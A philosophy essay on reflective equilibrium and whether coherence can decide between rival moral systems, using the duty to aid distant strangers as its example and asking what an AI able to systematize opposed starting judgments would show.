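# Rival reflective equilibria: what follows if an AI can make opposed moral starting points equally coherent

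## Reflective equilibrium, and how opposed judgments can each be made coherent

Reflective equilibrium is a method for working out what to believe about right and wrong, and also the state the method aims to reach. A person starts with moral judgments she already holds, looks for general principles that would account for them, and then adjusts judgments and principles until they fit each other. John Rawls named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Carl Knight, in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and adds that philosophers use it far more often than they endorse it by name. Anyone who proposes a principle, tests it on examples and then revises either the principle or her view of the examples is probably using it.

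Because reflective equilibrium assesses moral views by their coherence, two people who start from opposed judgments could each apply it carefully and reach equally coherent systems that contradict each other. Philosophers have argued about this possibility since the 1970s. Artificial intelligence gives it a new form, because a machine that is good at finding principles could build a coherent system on request from whatever starting point a user supplies.

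### How the method works

The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* traces the procedure to a question about logic in Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman held that people justify a rule of inference by showing that it fits the particular inferences they accept, and that they correct particular inferences when these clash with rules they refuse to give up. Suppose a gambler has watched a fair coin land heads five times and concludes that tails is due. She also accepts that the tosses of a fair coin do not affect each other, and that rule accounts for many of her other inferences, so she has to give up the conclusion about tails. In other cases the rule is at fault. The rule that whatever has always happened will go on happening implies that a man of ninety who has woken up every morning of his life will never die. Nobody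 accepts that conclusion, so the rule has to change.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) applies the procedure to justice, crediting Goodman in a footnote. He starts only from *considered judgments*, which a person makes calmly, confidently and without standing to gain from the answer. One of his examples is that religious intolerance is unjust. He thinks people are much less sure about the right distribution of wealth and look to principles for guidance there. The person then searches for principles that yield her firm judgments and settle the doubtful ones. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she amends the principle or withdraws the judgment, going back and forth until the two agree. Even her firmest convictions are only "provisional fixed points", and a new case or argument may later upset the balance.

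The rule for which judgments count can by itself decide which principle wins. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (2006), imagines two principles, P and Q, that each give a verdict on the same ten cases. A person leans weakly towards all ten of P's verdicts. She is completely confident of one of Q's verdicts and has no confidence in the other nine. If only confident judgments count, Q wins because P matches none of them. If weak leanings count as well, P does better in nine of the ten cases. Knight would drop the confidence requirement, which Rawls keeps.

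Rawls also describes two readings of the method, which he later named. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person considers only principles that more or less match the judgments she already has, and she smooths out the irregularities. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she considers every principle to which she might plausibly conform her judgments, together with the philosophical arguments for each, and the result has to fit her background views about subjects like psychology, economics and the nature of persons. Rawls thinks that moral philosophy is concerned with the wide kind. He doubts that anyone can reach it, since nobody can examine every possible theory, so he settles for comparing his own theory with a few familiar rivals.

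Narrow reflective equilibrium need not bring opponents closer together, and whether the wider search does is disputed. According to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, one person's narrow equilibrium might be utilitarian (what matters is the total of well-being), another's Kantian (persons have claims that no total can override) and a third's libertarian, and the narrow method gives no way of choosing among them. For some purposes that is harmless. Rawls compares describing a person's sense of justice to writing a grammar for the sentences that a native speaker finds well formed. If two speakers have different grammars, nobody asks which is correct. But two people whose equilibria differ over whether they must give away their savings do disagree, and we can ask which of them is right.

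*Coherence*, in this literature, means more than consistency. The earlier Stanford entry treats consistency as a weak requirement and adds that some of the beliefs must support or best explain others. "Torture is wrong" and "one should return borrowed books" are consistent, but neither supports or explains the other. A principle about what people owe each other that explained both would make the set more coherent, so coherence comes in degrees. *Systematizing* is finding a small set of principles from which many judgments follow. *Underdetermination* occurs when the admissible inputs and the method allow more than one conclusion.

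### The duty to aid distant strangers

Many people hold these three judgments together. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in, though it will ruin his clothes. Distance in itself makes no difference to what we owe someone. And a person with an ordinary income does nothing wrong in spending some of it on restaurant meals and holidays. Suppose that a donation of about the price of the clothes would save a child overseas. If distance is irrelevant and there is no other relevant difference between the cases, then someone who spends that money on a restaurant meal is in the same position as a passer-by who keeps walking. Anyone who holds all three judgments must either give one up or find another difference between the cases.

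Philosophers have reached opposite conclusions from this starting point. McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, cites Peter Unger as following Peter Singer in the intuitive idea that mere physical proximity cannot matter morally. Frances Kamm defends complex principles that allow nearness to matter. The account below simplifies both positions, and Singer, Unger and Kamm might each reject some steps.

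Someone who starts from the judgment that distance is irrelevant can explain why the passer-by must act with a short principle, that anyone who can prevent something very bad by making a comparatively small sacrifice must do so. This principle covers both the child in the pond and the child overseas. She then has to give up the judgment about restaurant meals, along with thousands of similar judgments about things like concert tickets, birthday presents and a second pair of shoes. She also can't stop at one donation, because there are other children to help, and she must keep giving until giving more would hurt her about as badly as it would help. She has to explain why this sounds so strange, and her explanation will probably be psychological. The child in the pond is visible, and for most of human history people could help only strangers who were close by, so human feelings about rescue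 never had to reach any further. Knight reports that Singer argues in this way about a different case, attributing the common reluctance to push a man off a footbridge, even to save others, to the conditions in which human emotions evolved.

Someone who starts from the permissibility of ordinary spending works the other way. He is sure that the diner is not as bad as the passer-by who keeps walking, asks what makes the difference, and settles on nearness. A person must rescue those near him even at some sacrifice, but owes distant people less, perhaps a modest share of his income. His everyday judgments survive almost intact, but he gives up a general judgment that looked about as secure as any in ethics. He also has to say what nearness is, and whether it is measured from the rescuer to the victim or from the rescuer to the danger. Suppose a man could save a drowning child on another continent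 by pressing a button in front of him. If the man must press it, the principle needs a clause about means within reach. A charity's donation page then seems to count as such a means, so the principle needs a further clause to exclude it. He can explain the judgment he has rejected by saying that people confuse the true thought that a distant life is worth as much as a near one with the different thought that everyone alive has the same claim on them.

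Both sides keep the judgment about the child in the pond, so that case cannot settle their disagreement. Rawls remarks that people are especially likely to revise a judgment when they find an explanation of it that undermines their confidence in it. But each side has such an explanation of the judgment it discards, so these explanations cannot settle the disagreement either.

Which system does better depends on how one measures them. One measure is *description length*, the number of bits needed to state a set of principles and their exceptions. Relative to the judgments most people start with, the demanding system has a short principle and many exceptions, while the nearness system has long principles and few exceptions. Either could have the shorter total, depending on how many everyday judgments are counted and how much weight each gets. The choice of weights also affects which theories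 are easier to defend. McPherson points out that a methodology which favours plausible general principles over verdicts on cases makes standard forms of consequentialism, the family of views on which only outcomes matter, much easier to defend, and principles like Kamm's much harder. Rawls's method gives neither kind of judgment automatic priority, since it allows considered judgments at every level of generality, though Singer has complained that in practice it favours judgments about particular cases.

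A defender of the demanding system might try to exclude the judgment that ordinary spending is permissible before the search for coherence begins. Rawls excludes judgments from which the judge stands to gain, and almost everyone who thinks ordinary spending is permissible benefits if it is. This objection has some force. But people also think it permissible for strangers to spend money on holidays, from which they themselves gain nothing. And a rule that excluded every judgment in which the judge had any stake would exclude most of everyday morality, including much that the demanding side wants to keep.

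### Three sources of multiplicity

After describing the ideal form of reflective equilibrium, Rawls asks whether such a state exists and, "If so, is it unique?" He allows that the judgments people begin with, the course of their reflection, or both may affect which equilibrium they reach. He sets the question aside as beyond reach. For the purposes of his book, he assumes that people in equilibrium will either roughly agree or divide along a few lines that the traditional doctrines already mark out. He adds that if their conceptions of justice differ, the ways in which they differ will be of the first importance.

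People who start from different judgments, as in the example of the distant strangers, can reach different equilibria. When they do, *convergence between persons* fails. Critics of the method, including Ronald Dworkin, have raised this kind of conflict since the 1970s. Knight describes the resulting objection that if two people can each follow the method properly and reach conflicting views, justification looks relative to the person reflecting.

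A single person can also reach different conclusions from the same starting point, which is a failure of *convergence within a person*. For example, a woman might hold all three judgments about aid with equal confidence. If she first meets the comparison between the pond and the overseas child, she may decide that her spending is indefensible and read every later argument in that light. If she first reviews a month of her expenses and finds nothing to be ashamed of, the same comparison may persuade her that nearness must matter after all. Or she may decide that there is a limit on how much anyone must sacrifice over a lifetime, and keep all three judgments.

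McPherson calls this path dependence. A person could meet all the reasonable moral arguments in vastly many orders, and he thinks it very plausible that these would not all lead her to a single theory, or even to a cluster of similar ones. If so, there may be no fact about what she would believe in wide equilibrium, only facts about what she would believe after meeting the arguments in a particular order. He draws on psychological experiments in which the order of two thought experiments changes how people judge them. In a 2015 study that Knight cites, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found order and framing effects even among professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced them. Such experiments show that order can shift the judgments that go into the method, but they fall far short of showing that the effect would outlast years of reflection on every argument,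 as McPherson's claim about the ideal state requires.

Knight reports an objection from D. W. Haslett, who argued that principles and judgments may fit each other equally well in several combinations. Coherence then requires a person to choose one of two contradictory principles but gives her no basis for deciding which.

Ties are harder to remove than path dependence. A patient reasoner could follow every route open to her and compare the end points, and if one is best, she would stop at another only through haste. In a tie, no single end point is best, so comparing them all doesn't settle where she should stop. Nor does it remove disagreements that come from different starting judgments, as long as the quality of an end point depends partly on how well it fits the judgments a person started with.

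### The worry about AI

In 1987, Michael DePaul described a conservative version of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their judgments only to remove conflicts among them, and the strength of each initial commitment determines which judgment gives way. Once the starting judgments are in place, he remarked in a passage Knight quotes, "perhaps a machine" could do the rest. DePaul himself preferred a radical version, in which reflection can overturn any initial commitment and experiences other than argument, such as watching a film, may legitimately change someone's moral view.

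Language models that argue for either side of a question on request make it worth taking DePaul's phrase literally. The argument that results draws its parts from older moral epistemology and has no single author:

1. An AI that is a strong systematizer can reach reflective equilibrium from either of two opposed sets of starting judgments. (Empirical.)
2. The two systems that it reaches are equally coherent. (Empirical, once someone has fixed a measure of coherence. The choice of measure is philosophical.)
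3. The two systems contradict each other on some moral question, and they cannot both be right about it. (The contradiction is a matter of logic. That they cannot both be right is a philosophical claim, which a relativist would deny.)
4. Coherence gives a reason to prefer one system to another only if the one is more coherent than the other. (Philosophical.)
5. Therefore coherence cannot decide between them.

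The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 4. Step 1 describes where the two systems come from, and step 3 is included because there would be nothing to decide if the systems did not conflict.

An equilibrium is a state of somebody's beliefs. Knight insists that a perfectly coherent set of judgments and principles is irrelevant to a person who does not hold those judgments. Strictly, then, the first premise is that an AI can produce a system that someone with the given starting judgments could come to accept. This is a modest claim for narrow equilibrium, and philosophers writing on the duty to aid have gone a long way towards establishing it without AI. An AI would add more such systems, including some for views that never attracted a talented defender. The premise is much stronger for wide equilibrium, because the AI would have to consider every relevant theory and argument and still reach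 an equilibrium from each of the opposed starting points. If Rawls is right that nobody can survey all those theories and arguments, no experiment will test this directly.

Exact equality in coherence, as in the second premise, would be something of a coincidence. The worry still arises if the differences are small, or if which system is more coherent depends on the measure chosen, as it may with the demanding system and the nearness system.

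The argument shows only that opposed judgments can each be made coherent. To conclude that the method itself cannot decide between them, one must also assume that coherence is all the method offers, and Knight denies this in his 2006 paper. He supposes two packages of principles, judgments and background theories that contradict each other. Each is coherent within itself, and nothing outside them bears on the choice. After full reflection he accepts one of them. He argues that his reason cannot be coherence, since the chains of support begin and end inside each package. He simply believes the one and disbelieves the other, and he grants that someone else in his place could have followed the same procedure to the opposite result. Knight is content with that because he thinks a belief that has survived reflection has some credibility of its own, however slight. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath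 are less easily satisfied, since a person might believe, calmly and with full confidence, that killing at random is a duty.

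## The case that coherence is not enough

Kelly and McGrath's believer in random killing is a late example in a line of criticism that began soon after Rawls published *A Theory of Justice*. The critics grant that reflection can bring a person's principles and judgments into agreement, but they argue that this agreement gives no one a reason to accept the result unless there was already some reason to trust the initial judgments.

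### Singer and Brandt on the starting judgments

*Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974), by Peter Singer, was an early attack on the method. Singer suspected that our intuitive verdicts on particular cases are probably left over from religions that people have since abandoned, from "warped views of sex and bodily functions", or from practices that once helped a group to survive (quoted in Yuri Cath's 2016 handbook chapter, *Reflective Equilibrium*). If Singer is right, principles chosen to fit these judgments only summarize inherited prejudice.

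Singer contrasted Rawls with Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian whom Rawls had claimed as an earlier user of reflective equilibrium. Schmidt reconstructs Singer's reading of Sidgwick in *Sidgwick, Reflective Equilibrium and the Triviality Charge*. On that reading, Sidgwick derived his moral theory from a few abstract principles that he found self-evident. Sidgwick also argued that utilitarianism fits common-sense morality quite well. Singer considered this an ad hominem argument, which might persuade people who already accept common-sense morality but plays no part in justifying the theory.

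A principle can seem self-evident and still be false, so Sidgwick, as Singer reads him, also checks whether it is precise, whether it conflicts with other principles that seem self-evident, and whether other people agree. If two careful people each found the other's axiom plainly false, Sidgwick would have much the same difficulty as Rawls.

Singer also charged Rawls with subjectivism. He argued that if a moral theory is valid because it fits someone's judgments, then a different theory is valid for a person or culture with different judgments. Schmidt replies that Singer confuses an account of justification with an account of truth. A jury may be justified in a guilty verdict because the evidence fits together, but the defendant is guilty only if he committed the crime. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium claim only that coherence justifies moral beliefs, so they can accept that a justified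 moral belief may be false. This answers the charge of subjectivism but does not show that the starting judgments deserve any trust.

By 2005, Singer no longer objected to wide reflective equilibrium, provided that it could end in the rejection of all our ordinary moral beliefs. But he complained that a method this wide is no longer distinctive, because even building a system on self-evident axioms counts as using it. Schmidt answers that the method still excludes philosophers who treat some belief as beyond question.

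According to 金's Japanese-language study *シンガーによるロールズの反照的均衡批判*, Singer mainly objects that reflective equilibrium treats ethics like the testing of a scientific theory. Scientists test theories against observations because they have reason to think the world causes those observations. A moral philosopher who tests principles against judgments needs some comparable reason to trust the judgments.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt distinguished *credence*, how strongly a person believes something, from *credibility*, how much there is to be said for believing it. In a passage that Knight quotes, he objects that nobody has given a reason to think that "initial credence levels, for a person, correspond to credibilities". A set of beliefs could then be as coherent as a good novel and no more credible. As Cath describes the general worry, coherence can amplify whatever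 justification a set of beliefs already has but cannot create any. Agreement among ten witnesses is good evidence if each of them saw something, but if they all made up their stories, a detective learns nothing about the crime from their agreement.

Brandt's demand can be met for grammar. Millgram (2014) argues in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* that linguists may rely on what native speakers find well formed because a language is a means of communication, so its users have to share its conventions and be able to correct each other's mistakes. The real grammar of English could not turn out to be the one in a German textbook, without anybody knowing it. Millgram concludes that facts about language make the method legitimate in linguistics, and that anyone who wants to use it elsewhere has to find facts that justify it there. He finds some in Rawls's political theory. Political institutions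 collapse if citizens find them unreasonable, and principles in reflective equilibrium are more or less bound to seem reasonable to the people who hold them. But this is a reason to want principles that citizens can accept, and citizens might accept principles that treat some outsider very badly.

Knight replies that Brandt's objection neglects the process of reflection. Someone who has never reflected typically has moral views that cover few cases, contradict each other and take account of few arguments. Her views become more credible when she repairs these faults. That seems right when comparing one person's views before and after reflection, but it does not help when two people have both reflected and still disagree.

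As an alternative, Brandt asks in *The science of man and wide reflective equilibrium* (1990) which moral system fully rational people would choose for a society where they would spend their whole lives, and he compares the answer with Rawls's result. Rawls's method relies on people's moral judgments, while Brandt's relies on what they want. Whether Brandt's method produces a single answer depends on whether fully rational people would want the same things. Someone who cares mainly about her family might want different rules about aid from someone who cares equally about family and strangers.

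### Kelly and McGrath's argument

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath's *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (*Philosophical Perspectives*, 2010) makes fewer assumptions about where moral judgments come from. Kelly and McGrath also do not base their case on the fact that the method can lead to false beliefs, since any method can if its inputs are bad. As Cath reports, they point out that even the scientific method would consistently lead to falsehoods in a world where the available evidence was misleading or unrepresentative, and nobody gives up science for that reason.

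Kelly and McGrath's main objection to reflective equilibrium is separate from the problem that people may not converge. If one person ends up believing that the rich must give away most of their money and another ends up denying it, at least one of them is wrong. This shows that the method can lead to error, but so can science. Convergence would not be enough to save the method either. If everyone started with the judgment that random killing is a duty, they might all converge on it, and the objection would apply to all of them.

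The objection is that someone could use the method flawlessly and end up with beliefs that are *unreasonable* for her to hold. Kelly and McGrath compare moral inquiry to the study of fruit flies. A biologist using the best possible method may reach a false conclusion because the flies in her laboratory happen to be unusual, but her conclusion is still reasonable given the flies she had. If she could follow a method flawlessly and end up with unreasonable views about fruit flies, it could not be the best method for studying them. Methods of moral inquiry should meet the same standard.

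Kelly and McGrath imagine a man who believes that one must occasionally kill at random. His belief meets Rawls's conditions on considered judgments, it is stable, and he knows all the relevant non-moral facts. They see nothing incoherent in this description. He could adjust his principles and his other judgments with perfect care and still hold the belief at the end. They think it obvious that he would be unreasonable to hold it.

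A defender might compare reflective equilibrium to modus ponens, the rule that allows a person to infer B from A together with "if A, then B". Someone who applies modus ponens to unreasonable premises may well reach an unreasonable conclusion, and nobody blames the rule. Kelly and McGrath reject the analogy. Modus ponens is a single rule of inference, and nobody recommends it as the best way to find out about a whole subject, as defenders of reflective equilibrium do with their method. T. M. Scanlon calls it "the best way of making up one's mind about moral matters" and "the only defensible method". A defender could instead claim only that the method, like modus ponens, carries reasonableness from starting points to conclusions. That would concede the point at issue, since something else would have to make the starting points reasonable.

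Kelly and McGrath think this problem did not trouble more people earlier because of the examples used. Defenders of reflective equilibrium usually write about "our" considered judgments and pick ones their readers share, such as the injustice of religious intolerance. Readers agree that this judgment is a good place to start, but perhaps only because they think they know it is true. To test whether its being a *considered* judgment matters, Kelly and McGrath look at people whose considered judgments seem to us to have nothing in their favor. If being considered were enough, those judgments would be equally good starting points for the people who hold them. Kelly and McGrath find this idea less attractive the more such cases one considers.

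Cath suggests that we may call the believer in random killing unreasonable only because we can see overwhelming reasons against his view. Cath names him Bill and considers two versions of him. If Bill's other moral beliefs are much like ours, his belief in random killing will clash with nearly all of them, and careful reflection should soon get rid of it. If most of his other beliefs are perverse too, or if he is vastly more confident about random killing than about anything else, he will probably keep it. But then he is so unlike us that Cath finds it far less obvious that he is unreasonable.

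This is a good reply about Bill, but it works less well for more familiar people. Take a citizen of a slave-owning society who owns no slaves himself and believes that some people are slaves by nature. He agrees with us about promises, children, cruelty to neighbours and most of everyday life. He needs only one further principle, about who has a full claim on others, to reconcile these views with slavery. He may also have to explain away some sympathy for slaves, as other people explain away their reluctance to accept demanding principles about aid. His starting point is much closer to ours than the second Bill's is. Reflection removes the first Bill's belief, but it would not obviously remove his. Calling him unreasonable is also much less strange. He may be wrong about some facts, such as what slaves are capable of, and a wide equilibrium would have to correct those errors. He could still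 keep the moral principle if he is willing to restate it without them.

Knight offers a different defence. A scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism might apparently follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions, and we would not blame the procedure. But the creationist's commitment conflicts with observations, such as those of fossils, that he did not choose and that other scientists can repeat. The comparison helps only if ethics has something equivalent. The believer in natural slavery has only his other moral judgments to contend with, unless some of them have an authority that does not depend on his holding them.

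### Starting only from justified judgments

Kelly and McGrath suggest repairing the method by having a person start from all and only the judgments she is justified in holding at the time, rather than from all her considered judgments. This would exclude the judgment in favour of random killing. They acknowledge that it would then be natural to think "the most interesting part of the story" is what makes some starting points more reasonable than others and how people recognise this. The repair also casts doubt on an apparent advantage of the method, which was that it spared philosophers from positing a mysterious faculty of moral insight. Kelly and McGrath wonder whether the repaired method should still be called reflective equilibrium.

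The dispute about distant strangers shows how much the repair depends on the new test rather than on coherence. If the two opposed starting judgments are both justified at the outset, both pass the test, and the two sides can build the same two systems as before. If only one is justified, the test goes a long way towards settling the dispute before anyone has adjusted anything. Coherence is still useful elsewhere, for example in extending justified judgments to new cases and finding conflicts among them.

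Cath doubts that the repair even rules out a belief in random killing. Many philosophers hold that if something seems true to a person, and she has no reason to doubt it, she has some justification for believing it. On this view, Bill may well be justified from the start. Cath thinks the problem extends beyond this view, because on almost every account a person can have justified false beliefs, and it is hard to see why a belief in random killing couldn't be one of them. Kelly and McGrath could require *knowledge* instead, since nobody can know something false. But their objection might then become the complaint that the method may not lead to the truth, which they had set aside as unfair.

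Cath's argument here leaves out a possibility. A theory could allow justified false beliefs in general and still hold that nobody is ever justified in believing this particular falsehood, perhaps because anyone who understands what killing is has a reason against it. The repair would then succeed, but it would depend almost entirely on that theory, and two people who disagreed about ethics might well disagree about the theory too.

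Cath describes a view, drawn from William Lycan, that gives coherence a larger role in justification. On this view, simply holding a belief gives it a tiny amount of justification, but the belief cannot support others until it belongs to a coherent system. This answers the worry that coherence has nothing to amplify, without appealing to a mysterious faculty. But opposed starting judgments each get this initial justification, and if the systems built on them are equally coherent, coherence will amplify both.

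Many defenders of reflective equilibrium refuse to filter its inputs by whether they are justified. According to Knight, they think a person should decide what counts as justified during the process, while considering every relevant theory. That avoids assuming an answer in advance, but it also means that someone with a perverse starting point will use a standard of justification that he has adjusted to fit his other views. McPherson argues more generally that attempts to repair the method fail.

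### Edward on evil equilibria

Terence Rajivan Edward thinks Rawls's conditions give some protection. In a two-page draft, *Against evil reflective equilibrium* (2022), he imagines someone who judges in several crowded places that he must kill a few random people, and then adopts the principle that one must do so in any crowded situation. This person uses the method of reflective equilibrium, so he presumably thinks people ought to use it. Rawls tells its users to set aside judgments they make while upset or frightened. If people killed at random in every crowd, almost everyone would be frightened almost all the time, leaving few judgments to work with. The principle therefore conflicts with using the method meant to support it.

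Edward is right that a moral system reached by this method must leave room for people to use the method, and critics who say that the conditions place no limit on content have overlooked this. But the constraint is weak. The man in Kelly and McGrath's example thinks that one is required to kill only occasionally, and in a society with a few unexplained murders a year, many people would still be calm enough to reflect. Secret killings would frighten even fewer people. Someone could also restrict the killing to a small group whose members he does not expect to do any moral philosophy. The believer in natural slavery can do something similar, as long as the free citizens have enough calm to reflect. Edward himself asks in a footnote whether some evil principles that apply only in highly peculiar contexts might still be admitted.

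His constraint also does not help settle disagreements between decent people. A society that gives away most of its wealth and a society that mostly looks after its own members can both provide the calm that Rawls requires.

### What a capable AI adds

When two people reach conflicting equilibria, a defender of the method can suspect that at least one of them was careless. Millgram gives some reason to take this suspicion seriously. In his experience, coherent and well-worked-out positions are rare, and most positions, including his own, turn out to be incoherent when someone examines them on their own terms. If he is right, disagreements among moral philosophers are rather weak evidence of what the method would produce if used competently. The demanding system and the nearness system might each contain a contradiction that nobody has yet noticed.

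The point extends easily to AI, though neither Millgram nor Kelly and McGrath were writing about it. Suppose an AI started from each of the opposed judgments about aid, traced the consequences of every principle it tried, searched for counterexamples and revised whatever failed. If hostile experts then spent years examining the two finished systems without finding a serious flaw in either, it would be hard to keep blaming the disagreement on haste or lack of skill.

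This makes Kelly and McGrath's objection more vivid but not stronger. They already assume that the man in their example uses the method flawlessly. Cath, who rejects their conclusion, grants that flawless use could leave someone with crazy beliefs. They disagree about whether such a person would be *unreasonable*, and an AI's skill at finding principles doesn't help settle that.

The AI would strengthen a different argument, one based on the disagreements people actually have. A defender can treat evil equilibria as a remote possibility, like a world in which all the evidence misleads, and hope that careful reflection would bring most real people closer together. If the AI succeeded in building rival systems from common starting points, that would count against this hope. But a capable AI might instead find that many starting points, perhaps including some of the nastier ones, can't be made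 coherent without giving up the judgments that made them distinctive, which would support the hope.

Either result would be evidence about the method only if the AI had used it and had been ready to give up the judgment it started with. If a user tells an AI to defend a conclusion, the AI will keep it and adjust everything else, as a lawyer does for a client. Catherine Elgin, whom Knight quotes, warns that the mutual support in a system may come from "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations". Two polished systems produced in this way would show that the AI can argue well for both sides, not that flawless use of the method leads to both.

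Even an AI that followed the method honestly might not follow it flawlessly. Millgram compares finding the best grammar for a language to finding the shortest description of a body of data, and says the problem may be computationally hard, in which case people mostly have to settle for less than the best. The same could be true of moral systems. A defender could then no longer call the AI careless, but she could still say that neither of its systems was the best available from its starting point, and that the best ones might agree.

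## The case that rival equilibria can each be justified

Some defenders of reflective equilibrium, called *pluralists*, think that two people can each use the method properly, reach contradictory moral views, and both be justified. Catherine Elgin, who has built a general theory of knowledge around reflective equilibrium, accepts this. So does Tanja Rechnitzer, who has applied the method step by step to the precautionary principle (roughly, that people should guard against a serious danger before anyone has proved it). Andreas Freivogel interprets his computer simulations of the method as favouring pluralism.

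Elgin's definition of reflective equilibrium allows several equilibria. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, quote her as requiring that an account be "as reasonable as any available alternative" in light of the relevant earlier commitments. If two accounts are tied as the most reasonable, both meet this requirement. Which accounts meet it also depends on whose earlier commitments are relevant. The demanding system about aid and the nearness system might each be the most reasonable one available to the person who built it.

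People may also want different things from a theory. Baumberger and Brun, who develop Elgin's account, point out that virtues like simplicity, precision and breadth conflict, and that the right balance depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Someone who wants to understand the basic mechanisms of social segregation needs a simple model that applies widely, but someone predicting segregation in a specific area will accept a complicated one. Similarly, a person drafting rules for aid workers in an emergency might settle for a few blunt principles, while a philosopher with the same moral judgments keeps adding clauses. They could reach different equilibria without disagreeing about any case at the start.

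Pluralists can still reject some equilibria. Baumberger and Brun require that enough of a person's final commitments have some credibility independent of their coherence. A pluralist who adopts this condition can agree with Kelly and McGrath that the believer in random killing is unreasonable. But she must then say which commitments have such credibility, a question Kelly and McGrath left open in their own repair. If she says that only the true ones do, she will have to give up most of her pluralism.

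### Being justified and being right

David Lewis briefly sets out a pluralist view in the introduction to the first volume of his *Philosophical Papers* (1983). He thinks philosophers share the task of finding which equilibria survive examination, and that each philosopher must then settle on one. He imagines an opponent who says there is no god, while Lewis says there are countless gods, none of them in our world. Both may have taken account of every argument and counterexample, and neither need have made a mistake of method. But at least one of them is mistaken about the facts, and which one depends on what exists.

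Lewis relies on the distinction between justification and truth that Schmidt illustrated with a jury. A later confession can show that a jury convicted the wrong man, but Lewis's two philosophers have already considered everything that might show either of them to be wrong. Their disagreement could be permanent even though there is a fact about who is right.

This makes pluralism easy to combine with belief in moral facts, but it means we can't infer that a system is probably true from the fact that it is justified. A woman might learn that the demanding system and the nearness system are both justified for the people who hold them, even though at most one of them is right about what she must give. Baumberger and Brun accept a similar limit. They argue that reflective equilibrium is not enough for *understanding* a subject, because the person must also be able to use her theory, and the theory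 must meet some standard of rightness outside the equilibrium.

### Street's coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street thinks there is no such outside standard for claims about what people have reason to do. She is a *constructivist*, meaning she thinks the truth of these claims depends on the standpoint of someone who already values things. *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco 2018) sets out her idea that a normative claim is true for a person if it follows from that person's practical point of view. A man who values his health and knows that smoking will ruin it may have a reason to stop even if he hasn't noticed, so he can be wrong about his reasons. But he could no longer be wrong about them if he had worked out everything that follows from his values and the non-moral facts.

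On Street's view, both systems in the dispute about aid could be right. "I must give away my savings" might be true when said by the woman whose values lead to the demanding system, and "I need not" might be true when said by the man whose values lead to the nearness system. The two sentences would then be compatible, just as "I am hungry" and "I am not hungry" are when different people say them. Many people will find this hard to accept, because the two seemed to disagree about what anyone in their position must do. Constructivists therefore need an account of what "ought" means, which Schwartz and Velasco try to supply.

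Street tests her view on people with very strange values. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference plainly irrational, but Street thinks the man is making no mistake if he is fully coherent.

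It is hard to say what would make him coherent. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that criticizes Street's treatment, describes one of the readings she considers, on which the man's preferences change at midnight and he spends Tuesday regretting the operation he scheduled. Street observes that his earlier and Tuesday selves are then in conflict, and that he may have to plot beforehand to make sure he suffers on Tuesday. A critic could reasonably deny that such a man is coherent over time. To get a clear case of coherence, we have to change much more about him than one preference.

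Street's most uncomfortable example is an ideally coherent Caligula, borrowed from Allan Gibbard. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the relevant facts, and nothing else he values conflicts with this aim. Street accepts that he has conclusive reason to torture people for fun. Kantian constructivists like Christine Korsgaard try to avoid this result by arguing that valuing anything commits a person to valuing other people, which would make Caligula incoherent. Street does not think this commitment follows from merely valuing something.

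Two considerations make Street's position less alarming. Other people's reasons come from their own values, so nearly everyone else still has excellent reason to stop Caligula and lock him up. Street also thinks an ideally coherent Caligula would be extremely unlike any actual human being. A real tyrant usually also wants loyalty, safety or affection, and his cruelty puts these at risk. Street attributes the similarities among people's reasons to a shared human nature, which she regards as contingent.

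That second consideration is less reassuring for AI. Street writes about creatures with human bodies and a human history, but a developer might in principle give an AI starting values that no human has ever had. If the AI counts as valuing things at all, and is coherent, Street's view implies that it has reason to act on those values. People could shut it down, but on this view it would not have misunderstood its own reasons.

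Some philosophers will reject constructivism because of this, since they are surer that Caligula has a reason to stop than they are of any theory about where reasons come from. Wide reflective equilibrium allows this argument, because it treats theories about the nature of reasons as open to revision. Street may reply that the judgment about Caligula comes from someone who is not Caligula, and that it shows what *we* value. The two sides then hold something like rival equilibria about constructivism itself.

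### White's pill

Philosophers who study evidence in general have a parallel dispute. According to *uniqueness*, a body of evidence allows only one rational attitude to any given claim, and *permissivism* denies this. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends permissivism partly with cases like Gideon Rosen's example of palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. They have read the same papers, and it seems harsh to call half of them irrational. Uniqueness is harsher still on philosophers, since it implies, as *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* points out, that in every philosophical dispute over shared evidence, at least one side responds to that evidence less than rationally.

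Schoenfield also asks how many black ravens a person must see before she may believe that all ravens are black. If uniqueness is true, there is an exact number, perhaps 28, below which the belief is irrational. She doubts that the ability to reason well includes the ability to find such a number. Similarly, it would be odd if rationality required everyone seeking reflective equilibrium to give one general principle about distance the same weight as exactly 340 judgments about concert tickets and birthday presents.

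Someone who accepts uniqueness might still say that both systems of aid are justified because the people who hold them have different evidence. Alvin Goldman suggests something similar about jurors, who hear the same testimony but have lived different lives. Schoenfield thinks this explains some disagreements but not all. If every small difference in experience counted as evidence about dinosaurs, we couldn't say that a palaeontologist has more relevant evidence than a philosopher who has visited more grocery stores. Moral disagreement is harder because a person's starting judgments could themselves count as evidence. But the two sides can tell each other what they find obvious, and then both know what each side finds obvious. Anyone who says their evidence still differs must hold that a person's own moral impressions count as stronger evidence for her than other people's do.

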